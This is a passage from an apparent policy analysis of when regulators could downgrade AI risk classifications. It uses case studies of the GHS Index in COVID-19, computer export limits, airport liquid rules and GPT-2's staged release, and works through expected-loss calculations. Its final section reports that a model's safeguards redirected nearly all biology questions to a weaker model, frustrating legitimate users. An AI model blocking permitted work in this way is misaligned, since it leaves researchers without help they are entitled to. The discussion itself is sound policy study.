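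For a downgrade, a regulator would have to derive the baseline from the threat. It could decide how much harm is acceptable, estimate how many people would attempt an attack with the model's help, and work out what share of those attempts the defenses must stop. It would then need to know how a country's score relates to the share its defenses would stop. Nobody has established this relationship for AI misuse, but COVID-19 was an unusually direct test of whether a preparedness score predicts how well countries do in an emergency.

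### How the index did in the pandemic

The first GHS Index came out in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world. It used 140 questions to rate 195 countries on prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms, and general risk environment. The United States came first with 83.5 points and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. In late February 2020, President Trump cited the American ranking to argue that the country was well prepared.

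By mid-June, the United Kingdom had recorded 618 COVID-19 deaths per million people and the United States 359. New Zealand, which scored only 54 points in the index, had recorded 4. Kaiser and colleagues ranked 178 countries by deaths per million, and only 20 countries placed within 20 positions of their index rank. If the index had ordered the countries at random, about 39 would have been that close on average.

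Other early studies were no more encouraging. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* correlated countries' scores with their reported deaths, using the coefficient *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. For a useful index, *r* should be clearly negative. By July 1, 2020, it was 0.31 for the Global Health Security index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a similar assessment by the World Health Organization (WHO), so countries with higher scores tended to have somewhat more reported deaths. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* examined OECD countries and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

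An unfair comparison is a more likely explanation for these results than preparation being useless or even harmful. Countries with high scores tend to be richer, so they have more old people, who were at much greater risk from the virus. They are also better at counting their dead. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* links higher preparedness to more complete records. A country that tests few people can therefore appear to be doing well. Cyber data could have the same problem, since Australia's high rate of reported attacks may be partly due to its businesses being better at noticing them.

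The conclusion also depended on the date of the comparison. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) examined the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, *r* was 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 *r* was −0.55, the direction expected of a useful index.

### Adjusting for age and uncounted deaths

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to compare 183 countries more fairly. They used estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal times, which include unrecorded COVID-19 deaths. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for their age. A ratio of 2 means a country had twice as many excess deaths as expected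 for its age structure at American rates.

Before the age adjustment, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. After the adjustment it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, but the index accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation between countries. After a further adjustment for national income, a score 5 points higher went with a ratio 0.21 lower.

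These results depend heavily on how researchers estimate uncounted deaths. Ledesma and colleagues mainly used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they switched to estimates from the WHO and *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, the relationship disappeared. NTI, which publishes the index, helped lead the reanalysis. NTI's *New study shows robust pandemic preparedness strongly linked to lower COVID-19 mortality* presents the findings as evidence that investments in capacity "saved lives". That claim is too strong for a correlation that disappears with two other sets of estimates.

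Among the index's categories, the general risk environment predicted deaths best (*r* = −0.59), and within it, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60. Specific defenses were weaker predictors, and the correlations for exercising response plans (−0.12) and for emergency response operations (−0.03) were too weak to distinguish from zero. The United States had the highest score in 2021, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries had a lower death ratio. Ledesma and colleagues suggest that the country's risk environment may be a main reason, and they also mention conflicting state policies and mixed public messages.

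*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason to think that the index mostly reflects general development. The study covered 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all 59, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the relationship weakened and was not statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies had higher average scores (57.9 against 47.4) and fewer excess deaths, which produced much of the overall pattern. Real effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from preparation among similar countries.

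The index also worked poorly for islands. PHCC, a New Zealand public health organization, reports no meaningful relationship between islands' scores and their excess mortality. Islands could keep the virus out by closing their borders, but doing so seems to have lowered their scores. Australia's score for trade and travel restrictions fell from 100 in 2019 to 25 in 2021, although Australia had one of the lowest death ratios of any high-income country.

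On this evidence, a regulator can use such scores to identify broad differences between countries, but not to justify a downgrade. If a rich country's score rose from 60 to 70, the regulator could not tell from these studies how many deaths the improvement would prevent.

### An average can hide a missing defense

The GHS Index calculates a country's overall score by averaging its scores in six categories. Kaiser and colleagues point out that averaging lets good results on some indicators make up for bad ones on others. For example, GHS Index's *Australia* (2021) gives the country zero for "medical countermeasures and personnel deployment", which concerns getting medicines and health workers to where they are needed in an emergency. But this is one of seven indicators in one of six categories, so raising it from zero to 100 would add only 2.4 points to Australia's overall score of 71.1.

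Suppose three countries are scored on five defenses against hackers: secure logins, patching, mail filtering, help-desk checks and controls on suppliers. The score for each defense is the percentage of attacks it stops. The first country is equally good at all five. The second is better at four of them but scores zero on the fifth, and the third scores only 5 percent on the fifth.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
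|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for the five defenses | 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 87.5, 87.5, 87.5, 87.5, 0 | 87.5, 87.5, 87.5, 87.5, 5 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 71 |
| Geometric mean | 70 | 0 | 49 |
| Lowest score | 70 | 0 | 5 |

An attacker who picked a method at random would fail 70 percent of the time in both A and B. An attacker who knew about the gap would still fail 70 percent of the time in A but would always succeed in B. Country C has the highest average, although an informed attacker would succeed there 95 percent of the time. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, penalizes gaps more heavily than the average does, but it still gives C a fairly high 49. The lowest score is therefore the best guide to what an informed attacker could do. For the same reason, one DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders can matter more than average screening coverage.

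The lowest score can mislead when an attacker has to get past several defenses in a row. Suppose one country has three layers that each stop 70 percent of attacks, regardless of what the other layers do. Then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent, get through. Another country has two layers that each stop 95 percent and a third that stops nothing, so 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, get through. The second country lets through about a tenth as many attacks, even though its average and lowest scores are both worse.

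A regulator would therefore have to identify the routes an attacker could take before combining any scores. Logins, unpatched software and help desks are often alternative ways into a network, so each needs its own minimum. With a minimum of 60, for example, Country A would pass and the other two would fail. DNA screening, outbreak detection and vaccines mostly act one after another, so the regulator would need to estimate how much harm gets past all three. Jang and colleagues offer some support for minimums in health too. They think deaths may fall mainly once key functions such as early detection reach a working level, rather than steadily with each extra point.

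Minimums require better data than averages do, because one wrong number can decide the result. The GHS Index often gives a zero when its researchers find no public evidence, so Australia's zero doesn't necessarily mean that the country had no way to distribute medicines. A regulator should check whether the country actually lacks the defense or just hasn't documented it publicly before letting a single low score block a downgrade.

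### When a score becomes a target

If a downgrade depended on a score, governments and companies would have a reason to raise the score in the easiest way, which may not make people safer. The GHS Index (2021) scores many questions one point if a rule or an agency exists and zero if it doesn't. Australia, for example, got a point for having agencies responsible for enforcing biosecurity law. A government could earn such points by passing a law or naming an agency, even if it enforced nothing. If a country's score improves when fewer attacks are recorded, organizations can also raise it by looking for attacks less carefully.

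The same concern applies to a version of SCAF for companies, which Simons, Saeri and colleagues published in August 2026 in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*. The original framework treats society's resilience as the setting in which companies release their models, while the new version assesses how a company's decisions affect that resilience. It focuses on companies that deploy AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Its 16 indicators include how much agents can do without human approval, how quickly the company can stop them, whether it discloses incidents, and whether it gives others defensive tools.

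As a case study, Simons and colleagues searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages. The documents covered agent identity controls, capability testing and defensive security products well, but were weaker on firm limits for dangerous capabilities, emergency shutdown, public reporting of incidents and compensation for people harmed by agents. Simons and colleagues observe that coverage was strongest where resilience fits Microsoft's product strategy and weakest where commitments would conflict with its commercial interests. They studied only one company and don't claim that this holds for others.

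The case study measures what Microsoft has disclosed, and Simons and colleagues say they cannot verify that the company does what it describes. They did not score Microsoft, but they suggest that future scorecards could use the percentage of recommended actions covered. If a regulator rewarded high percentages, companies could raise theirs by publishing more documents with the right content. Simons and colleagues also propose testing whether the indicators are useful by checking whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe incidents. Rewarding high scores could weaken that relationship over time, so the regulator would have to repeat the check.

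Unannounced tests would make a score harder to inflate. Suppose 500 hospitals report that they have a working emergency plan, and inspectors stage drills at 30 of them, chosen at random. If 12 fail, about 40 percent of the plans probably don't work, although with so small a sample the true figure could be from about 23 to 59 percent. The regulator could then count only the share of plans likely to work, and hospitals would gain little from writing a plan they had never practiced.

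## Earlier controls that were relaxed: computer exports, airport liquids and GPT-2

Governments and companies have little experience of treating an AI capability as less dangerous because defenses improved, but they have loosened other controls on dangerous technology. The United States repeatedly raised the performance limit above which computer exports needed a license. European regulators let some airports drop the limit on liquids in hand luggage, restored it, and then began lifting it again. In 2019, OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 and then published it in stages. Only the airport decisions depended mainly on whether a defense worked.

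### Why the limit on computer exports kept rising

Powerful computers have many civilian uses, but governments also use them to break codes and design nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, American companies needed a license to sell a computer to certain countries if its performance was above a threshold. The US government measured performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, noted in its 1998 report *Export Controls* that a higher figure meant more raw computing power but didn't show how well a computer would do on a given task.

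From 1996, the government sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no license, while the government essentially banned exports to countries such as Iran, Iraq and Libya. The threshold mattered most for the third tier, about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Announced | Limit for third-tier countries (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
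| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002 raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. The National Defense Authorization Act of 1998 required the president to justify each increase to Congress by addressing whether other countries already sold computers in the newly permitted range, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect US national security.

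The justifications relied mostly on the first. If a Chinese laboratory could buy an equally fast machine elsewhere, the argument went, a license requirement would only cost American companies a sale. In August 2000, for example, the government expected computers of about 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so it set the limit at 28,000.

In *Export Controls* (2000), GAO agreed that the system was ineffective. Its reason was that people could link many ordinary computers into a cluster, which the government had not factored into the new limit. Clusters had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times that limit. The clusters pictured in the report included one at a research center in India, a third-tier country. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security."

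GAO also found that the government had hardly examined the danger. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the president's report covered 22 of them. The report stated that most of the countries concerned were unlikely to put such machines to military use, but the researchers behind the study it relied on had said they lacked the information to judge which countries could do so. In *Export Controls* (2001), GAO reached a similar conclusion about the next increase.

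### The forecast behind the 2002 increase

The justification for the limit of 190,000 MTOPS predicted that computers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which come close to that level, would be widely available in early 2002. *Export Controls* (2002) reports that, of the ten companies named in the justification, only Unisys was making such a machine when GAO contacted them. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one.

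The forecast had come from the computer industry, which had also asked for the increase. The Commerce Department could have run a formal study of foreign availability but did not. It told GAO that it lacked the resources for such studies and that industry had made its case informally. In its reply to the audit, Commerce insisted that its review had been thorough.

Defense officials told GAO that the new limit was based on the market and on what the government believed it could control, not on military uses. Yet in a 2001 report, the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS, a nineteenth of the new limit, would already be of significant use to China's weapons designers.

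Waiting a year to check the forecast would probably have done little harm. In 2001, companies applied for only 16 licenses to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved 15 of them, including six for China. The licenses usually came with conditions on where the buyer could keep the computer and how it could use it. These conditions were hard to enforce, and more than 700 checks on exported computers remained undone in January 2002. Raising the limit removed the conditions for computers below it, so the government lost much of its chance to learn where those computers went.

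### A control that stops working

The State Department conceded that the 2002 justification had shortcomings but maintained that the government could no longer control such computers effectively, because buyers could build clusters. GAO countered with an October 2001 Defense Department analysis, which had found that clusters did not match a single powerful machine. Experts had also told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. GAO's emphasis had shifted since 2000, when it cited clusters as proof that the controls were failing. Both of GAO's points can be true if clusters gave countries much of the computing power the licenses were supposed to deny them, but at greater cost and effort.

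Even if the State Department was right, its argument was about how well the control worked and didn't show that the danger had fallen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 buyers want a computer for a weapons program. A working control stops 90 of them, so 10 succeed. After clusters spread, the same control stops only 10, and 90 succeed. Abolishing it then raises the number from 90 to 100, which may be worth accepting to get rid of the paperwork. But the danger is already nine times what it was when the control worked, and the case for abolishing the control gets stronger as that danger grows.

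A company that wants a downgrade because rivals offer the same capability is making the State Department's argument. That argument may justify dropping a restriction that no longer achieves much, but a regulator could still keep the capability's risk classification high, so that duties to report incidents and fund defenses remain in force.

GAO recommended something similar in 2000, when it asked the Defense Department to work out which countermeasures the United States needed against countries that had gained computing power. In AI policy terms, GAO was asking the department to plan for adaptation. The government still had not done this six years later, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

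The government did replace its measure of performance. GAO had reported in 2000 that MTOPS depended too heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored factors such as how fast the computer retrieved data from memory. Actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. Commerce convened an expert panel in 2004, and in February 2006 the president adopted a new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance, with a limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion calculations per second, and the weighting depends on the type of processor.

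The formula was better, but the evidence had the same gaps. GAO could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 over other limits, because they had not documented the steps. Since 2002, Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions, and 28 of them would no longer have needed a license. Defense replied that listing every military use was impractical and that computers become obsolete within three to six years. GAO answered that a computer the United States considers outdated may still be useful to another country's military.

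None of these reviews measured the effects of the exports, so it is hard to say whether the increases did serious harm. The increases were only partly reversible, because a president could lower the limit for future sales but no rule could recover the machines already sold. In October 2022, the United States imposed new controls on advanced chips and supercomputers for China.

### Airport scanners and the 100-milliliter limit

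In August 2006, British police broke up a plot to destroy airliners with liquid explosives. Ordinary X-ray machines could not reliably distinguish such explosives from drinks, so airports began limiting liquids in hand luggage to containers of up to 100 milliliters, carried in a clear bag.

Newer airport scanners use computed tomography (CT), the technique hospitals use to image the body. They build a three-dimensional picture of a bag that staff can examine layer by layer, and they can detect both solid and liquid explosives. If the scanners work well enough, an airport can allow containers of liquid of up to two liters, even though the explosives are as dangerous as ever.

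The European Union also required suitable evidence. According to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024), the European Commission approved the scanners after tests under a joint European program reported that they met the required detection standard. The test reports are evidence of effectiveness under attack, at least against the explosives tested.

The UK went further and told airports in December 2022 to install the new scanners by June 2024. TTG's *Liquid rule reintroduced at six UK airports despite security upgrades* (2024) reported that many of the biggest missed the deadline and that the government gave them more time in April 2024. Six smaller airports had the scanners fully working and had dropped the liquid limit: Aberdeen, Leeds Bradford, London City, Newcastle, Southend and Teesside.

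On June 7, 2024, the government announced that the limit would return at all six airports on June 9. The Department for Transport's *DfT statement on airport liquid restrictions* (2024) gave the reason only as "further improvements" to the checkpoints. As a result, the airports that had adopted the new defense first had to change their rules again.

The EU followed on July 29. New technical information had shown that the approved scanners needed improvement, so as a precaution the Commission limited all of them to containers of up to 100 milliliters from September 1. Gulf Today's *European airports reimpose 100ml limit on liquid items in hand baggage* (2024) attributes the doubts to a technical report on the scanners' software. Only a minority of airports had relaxed the limit by then, according to Travel Weekly. One of them, Eindhoven Airport (2024), told passengers that the change was unrelated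 to the threat level.

The regulators acted on new evidence about the defense without waiting for an attack. The earlier approval was also based on tests, so passing a test does not permanently settle whether a defense works.

### How the limit was lifted again

Under the Commission's regulation, the restriction would end when test reports showed that a revised scanner met the detection standard. The regulation set no date. ACI EUROPE, the airports' trade association, regretted the lack of a timeline and asked for a plan with milestones, according to International Airport Review's *EU regulations change to restrict use of C3 scanners*. A fixed end date would have had the same flaw as a sunset clause, but regulators could have promised to test each scanner within a certain time, which would have protected airports from delay without deciding the result in advance.

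The UK recertified scanners from one manufacturer, Smiths Detection, in April 2025. The EU did so in July, as ACI EUROPE announced in *Europe's airports issue stark warning, calling for urgent EU leadership and action* (2025). ECAC's letter to Smiths Detection, *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)* (2025), describes an exceptional procedure for recognizing outside test results. Europe's aviation testing body had endorsed the procedure in March. Approval applied to particular scanner configurations, so airports with other manufacturers' machines had to keep the 100-milliliter limit. ACI EUROPE complained about the delay, and its members had an interest in using equipment they had already paid for.

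Restoring the airport liquids limit took two days in the UK and about five weeks in the EU. Lifting it again took about ten months. It is reasonable to lift the limit more slowly than to restore it, because a missed bomb could kill hundreds of people, while an unnecessary limit mostly makes passengers throw away items such as shampoo.

Most EU airports still lacked the technology in August 2025. *Europe's airports prepare to ease unpopular liquid rules* (Connor, 2025) reported the Commission's count of about 700 CT scanners in use or being installed in 21 countries, but the count does not show what share of airports or passengers they served. Frankfurt had the scanners at 40 of its nearly 190 lanes and had ordered 40 more. It kept the old limit everywhere because it could not tell passengers in advance which scanner they would get. If it had allowed large bottles in every lane, about four-fifths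 of the lanes would have used older equipment that could not check them properly.

Some airports have since dropped the 100ml limit. Heathrow did so in January 2026, after a £1 billion upgrade (IET, *Heathrow finally scraps 100ml liquid limit after £1bn scanner upgrade*). Zurich followed on June 26, once it had equipped all 26 lanes (Adams, 2026, *Zurich Airport Raises Liquid Limit to 2 Litres from June 26*). Shannon, in Ireland, lifted the limit on September 7. It had installed its scanners in 2021 but had to upgrade them first (Corry, 2026, *Shannon airport allows containers up to two litres*). Munich planned to end the limit at all its checkpoints later that month (the German broadcaster ntv, 2026, *An diesem Flughafen fällt die 100-Milliliter-Regel fürs Handgepäck ganz weg*).

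An airport can have a new scanner and still not be allowed to rely on it. *The UK's airport liquid rules for 2026* (Baker) lists seven UK airports that had dropped the 100-milliliter limit. At Luton and Manchester, passengers could leave liquids in their bags, but the limit still applied. Some of the new scanners are also so sensitive that ordinary bottles and food trigger extra searches by hand, and passengers must empty vacuum flasks because the scanners can't scan through the insulation.

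No known attack exploited the weak scanners while the limit was relaxed, but this is poor evidence that the scanners were good enough, because such plots are rare and only a minority of airports had changed the rule. The laboratory tests are better evidence. For AI, the most useful part of the precedent is probably the formal link between the relaxed rule and the defense. When the scanners' approval changed, the rule for passengers changed too, and airports could return to a procedure their staff already knew. A company that runs a model on its own servers could restore a restriction just as quickly, but nobody can do that for a model whose weights are public.

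### GPT-2 and its release in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a short passage with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others, or automate spam and phishing, so at first it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on November 5.

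OpenAI said at the start that it would revisit the decision after six months, but it didn't specify what level of misuse or detection accuracy would determine the outcome. It gave outside researchers early access but still made the decision itself. By November it had reported three main kinds of evidence.

OpenAI had looked for misuse of GPT-2 and found no strong evidence of it. That was mildly reassuring, but the 774-million-parameter version had been public for only 11 weeks, and the full model was not public at all. Anyone could run the published versions on their own computer, where OpenAI couldn't monitor them, and the text they produced carried no label. Spammers may also have decided that GPT-2 wasn't worth the trouble, but they might still use a better model. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that people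 could retrain GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda.

Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI argued that the increase since August was small, so publishing the full model would add little risk. It was measuring marginal risk against its own previous release. Small increases from successive releases can add up, however: the full model added 0.19 points to the August score, but the two releases after May together added 0.84.

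OpenAI had also built a detector that recognized about 95 percent of the full model's text. As with deepfake detectors, most of the text it flagged could still have been written by people if machine-written text was rare. OpenAI said the detector was not accurate enough to use alone and would need support from other signals, human judgment and public education. It did not measure how many platforms used such defenses, so the evidence did not show that society had caught up.

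In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full GPT-2 model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This was about six months after OpenAI's announcement, within the range of recent estimates for the lag between closed and open-weight models. After that, withholding OpenAI's original protected people much less, whether or not they had become better at recognizing machine-written text.

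### What critics said, and how the decision looks now

Many AI researchers objected to the original decision. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear and of making it harder for other scientists to reproduce its work. Hugh Zhang, writing in the online magazine The Gradient, compared GPT-2 to Photoshop. He argued that society had coped with doctored photographs because everyone knew about Photoshop, so wide access to GPT-2 would help people learn to distrust text as well.

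Zhang's argument about adaptation has some force, since people can't learn to doubt a capability they have never heard of. But knowing that fakes exist doesn't make people good at spotting them, and in later experiments people identified deepfakes barely better than chance. General distrust also does harm when it makes people doubt things that are true.

Seven years later, the critics appear to have been right about GPT-2 itself. Its text drifts off topic and contradicts itself, far better models are free to download, and no known large-scale harm depended on its release. But the uses OpenAI feared became practical with later models. In the university phishing trial, for instance, small open-weight models wrote tailored messages for about three cents each. Evidence that GPT-2 was rarely misused would have been a poor basis for predicting how dangerous those models were.

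The detection result also held up poorly over time. In January 2023, OpenAI released a tool for recognizing text written by many different AI models. In the company's own tests, it caught only 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it six months later because of its low accuracy. These results aren't directly comparable with the GPT-2 detector's because recognizing text from many models is harder, but that was the task defenders faced in 2023.

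Releasing GPT-2 in stages let OpenAI stop if one version caused trouble, but the company could not undo a stage because people had already copied the weights. If misuse had surged in September 2019, OpenAI could have withheld the full model, but the 774-million-parameter version would have stayed in circulation. OpenAI chose a more reversible release for its next model, GPT-3, which it offered in 2020 through an online service from which it could remove users. It did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025.

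The three cases differ most in whether the evidence concerned a defense and whether anyone could go back.

| Control | Evidence for relaxing it | Could the step be undone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer exports | Forecasts that similar machines would be widely available, with little analysis of military uses | For future sales only | The limit rose nearly a thousandfold from 1993 to 2002; GAO's reviews did not measure the effect on security |
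| Airport liquids | Laboratory tests of how well scanners detect explosives | Yes, within days or weeks | Regulators restored the limit in 2024 and began approving improved scanners in 2025 |
| GPT-2 | No strong evidence of misuse, a small gain in credibility over the previous version, and about 95 percent detection | No, once the weights were public | No known large-scale harm from GPT-2, but later models made the feared uses practical |

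## Weighing early relaxation against a fixed classification

A regulator should want stronger evidence before taking a step it can't undo. Regulators could restore the limit on airport liquids within weeks, for example, but nobody could take back GPT-2 once it was released. How much stronger the evidence should be depends on how much harm would follow if the defenses turned out to be too weak, and on what society loses while the restrictions stay in place.

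Let *q* be the chance that society's defenses are inadequate, *L* the added loss from relaxing the restrictions if they are, and *C* the cost of keeping the restrictions for another period, such as a year. *C* includes research that takes longer and defenders who have to work with weaker tools. If the defenses are adequate, relaxing causes no added loss. Relaxing therefore pays when

*q* × *L* < *C*

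Suppose *C* is $2 billion a year and *L* is $200 billion. These figures and those in the calculations below are illustrative. The break-even value of *q* is 2/200, or 1 percent. At 5 percent, the expected loss from relaxing is $10 billion, five times the cost of waiting. At 0.1 percent, the expected loss is $0.2 billion, but a regulator with a fixed classification would keep paying $2 billion a year to avoid it.

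The rule assumes that waiting a year brings better defenses, a clearer test or some other benefit. If nothing would change, the regulator would face the same choice a year later, so it should compare *q* × *L* with the total cost of all the years it expects to wait. Waiting ten years would cost $20 billion, which raises the break-even value of *q* to 10 percent.

*L* includes only losses that the restrictions would have prevented, so it shrinks if an equally capable open-weight model comes out, even if defenses have not improved.

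### How much evidence the 1 percent threshold requires

A regulator with little to go on might start with *q* at 50 percent. Suppose it then runs a simulated attack that adequate defenses withstand 95 percent of the time and inadequate ones 20 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such situations, 500 would involve adequate defenses, of which 475 would pass, and 500 would involve inadequate defenses, of which 100 would pass. So 100 of the 575 passes, or about 17 percent, would come from inadequate defenses. Further independent passes lower *q* in the same way:

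| Independent passes | *q* | Expected loss from relaxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $100 billion |
| 1 | 17% | $35 billion |
| 2 | 4.2% | $8.5 billion |
| 3 | 0.9% | $1.8 billion |

Three passes are just enough, but a regulator who started at 80 percent would need a fourth. Requiring a perfect record would also reject adequate defenses about 14 percent of the time, because they would fail at least one of three tests.

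Real tests are rarely independent. Suppose one in ten inadequate defenses has a weakness that none of the tests detects, so it passes as often as an adequate defense. Suppose also that the other nine fail a little more often than before, so inadequate defenses as a group still pass 20 percent of the time. A single pass still leaves *q* at 17 percent, but three passes leave it at about 9 percent, and further passes cannot bring it below that.

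Shared weaknesses of this kind are common. DNA screening tools from different developers all look for similarity to known threats, so a sufficiently unfamiliar design could get past all of them. All nine academic deepfake detectors in one study were trained on the same 2019 dataset. Tests run before a downgrade also share a weakness, because few real attackers have had the capability by then.

Defenses can also fail in combination. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on Charles Perrow, who argued that it is difficult or impossible to foresee how failures will interact in complex, tightly connected systems. For example, a bank's logins and payment checks might each pass a test but both depend on the same phone network.

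A regulator should therefore look for kinds of evidence that are prone to different errors. A simulated attack by one team, an inspection of coverage by another, and loss records from the months after an open-weight release would together be stronger evidence than three simulated attacks by the same team.

### The value of being able to go back

If the regulator can restore restrictions quickly, *L* shrinks to the loss that occurs before then. Suppose the $200 billion accumulates evenly over five years, at $40 billion a year. If the regulator notices the problem and restores the restrictions within three months, the loss is $10 billion. The break-even value of *q* rises to 20 percent, and one pass is enough.

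| Time until restrictions return | *L* | Break-even *q* | Independent passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $10 billion | 20% | 1 |
| 6 months | $20 billion | 10% | 2 |
| 1 year | $40 billion | 5% | 2 |
| Never | $200 billion | 1% | 3 |

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off access. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic blocked, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder points out that the company did this voluntarily. A downgrade that relied on such monitoring would have to make it compulsory.

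Publishing a model's weights removes this option. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* notes that the Chinese developer Z.ai released a model under a license that lets anyone use, modify or sell it, and run it forever. A stricter license would do little to stop criminals, who could ignore it and keep their copies.

Waiting is therefore worth more when the next step is to publish weights. After two passes, *q* is 4.2 percent. If the regulator can restore restrictions on a hosted model within three months, relaxing them has an expected loss of about $0.4 billion, well below the $2 billion cost of waiting a year. Publishing the weights has an expected loss of $8.5 billion. If the regulator waits a year and allows publication only after a third pass, the delay costs $2 billion, and an expected loss of about $1.7 billion remains because a fifth of inadequate defenses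 would pass. The total of $3.7 billion is less than half the expected loss from publishing immediately.

This reasoning works best for harms such as fraud, which stop growing when the criminals lose their tools. It works poorly for a pandemic. If someone used a model to start one in the first month, restoring the restrictions in the third would not stop it spreading, so *L* would stay close to its full value. An attacker could also save the model's answers and use them a year later. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes a similar point about data on dangerous viruses, which nobody can take back once it is on the open web. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would control certain biological data the way hospitals protect health records.

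### Relaxing in steps

A regulator can relax the restrictions for some users before others. Suppose verified scientists bear $1.2 billion of the $2 billion yearly cost. Because a company can check who they are and monitor their use, opening access only to them exposes society to 2 percent of the possible loss, or $4 billion. The break-even value of *q* for this step is 1.2/4, or 30 percent, so a single pass is enough.

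The remaining restrictions now cost $0.8 billion a year and guard against a loss of $196 billion. The break-even value for relaxing them as well is about 0.4 percent, and reaching it would take four passes instead of three. A good partial step weakens the case for a full downgrade because there is less to gain from going further once the people who need access most have it.

Companies have started taking similar steps. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives a less restricted service to institutions selected partly on their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Anthropic has a verification program for life science professionals. The five cases in Gounder's account also involved scientists, so a credential alone isn't enough. Companies would have to keep monitoring the people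 they have vetted.

### What should bring restrictions back

A reinstatement trigger reduces *L* only if it works quickly, because losses continue until someone notices the problem and restores the restrictions. At $40 billion a year, each month of delay costs about $3.3 billion. The FBI's yearly fraud figures would be a poor trigger, since a problem that began in January might not show up in them until the following year. Weekly reports from a sample of banks would be much better, even if they covered fewer losses.

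The regulator should set the trigger before relaxing anything, because companies and their customers will come to depend on the wider access and will then have a reason to dispute evidence against it. The trigger should name a measure, a level and a deadline for acting. It should also cover changes that make the earlier tests out of date, such as the release of a much stronger model or the end of a policy that the downgrade relied on.

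Changing the rules also costs money, because companies must adjust their safeguards and users must change how they work. Suppose each change costs $0.5 billion and *L* is $10 billion. Relaxing the restrictions then pays only if the expected loss is below $1.5 billion, or *q* is below 15 percent. Once they are relaxed, restoring them pays only if the expected loss is above $2.5 billion, or *q* is above 25 percent. Between 15 and 25 percent, the regulator should keep the current rule. The regulator therefore needs stronger evidence to relax the restrictions than to keep them relaxed.

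This gap prevents constant switching but still lets the regulator respond before it is certain. The regulator would restore the restrictions at a *q* of 25 percent, even though it would still believe the defenses were three times as likely to be adequate as inadequate. If the defenses had passed two tests and then failed one, *q* would rise from 4 to 41 percent, and the restrictions should return. If they had passed three before failing one, *q* would be 13 percent, and the regulator could leave the relaxation in place and test again soon.

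For a capability with an *L* of $200 billion, the same calculation gives limits of 0.75 and 1.25 percent. Relaxing the restrictions would take four passes, and a single failure afterward would push *q* to about 3 percent, enough to bring them back. If the loss could not be undone, the restrictions would return too late for harm that had already begun, which is another reason to relax restrictions on such capabilities last.

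### What restrictions cost biologists

The drawbacks of restriction are best documented in biology. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its safeguards redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while the company built a more precise filter.

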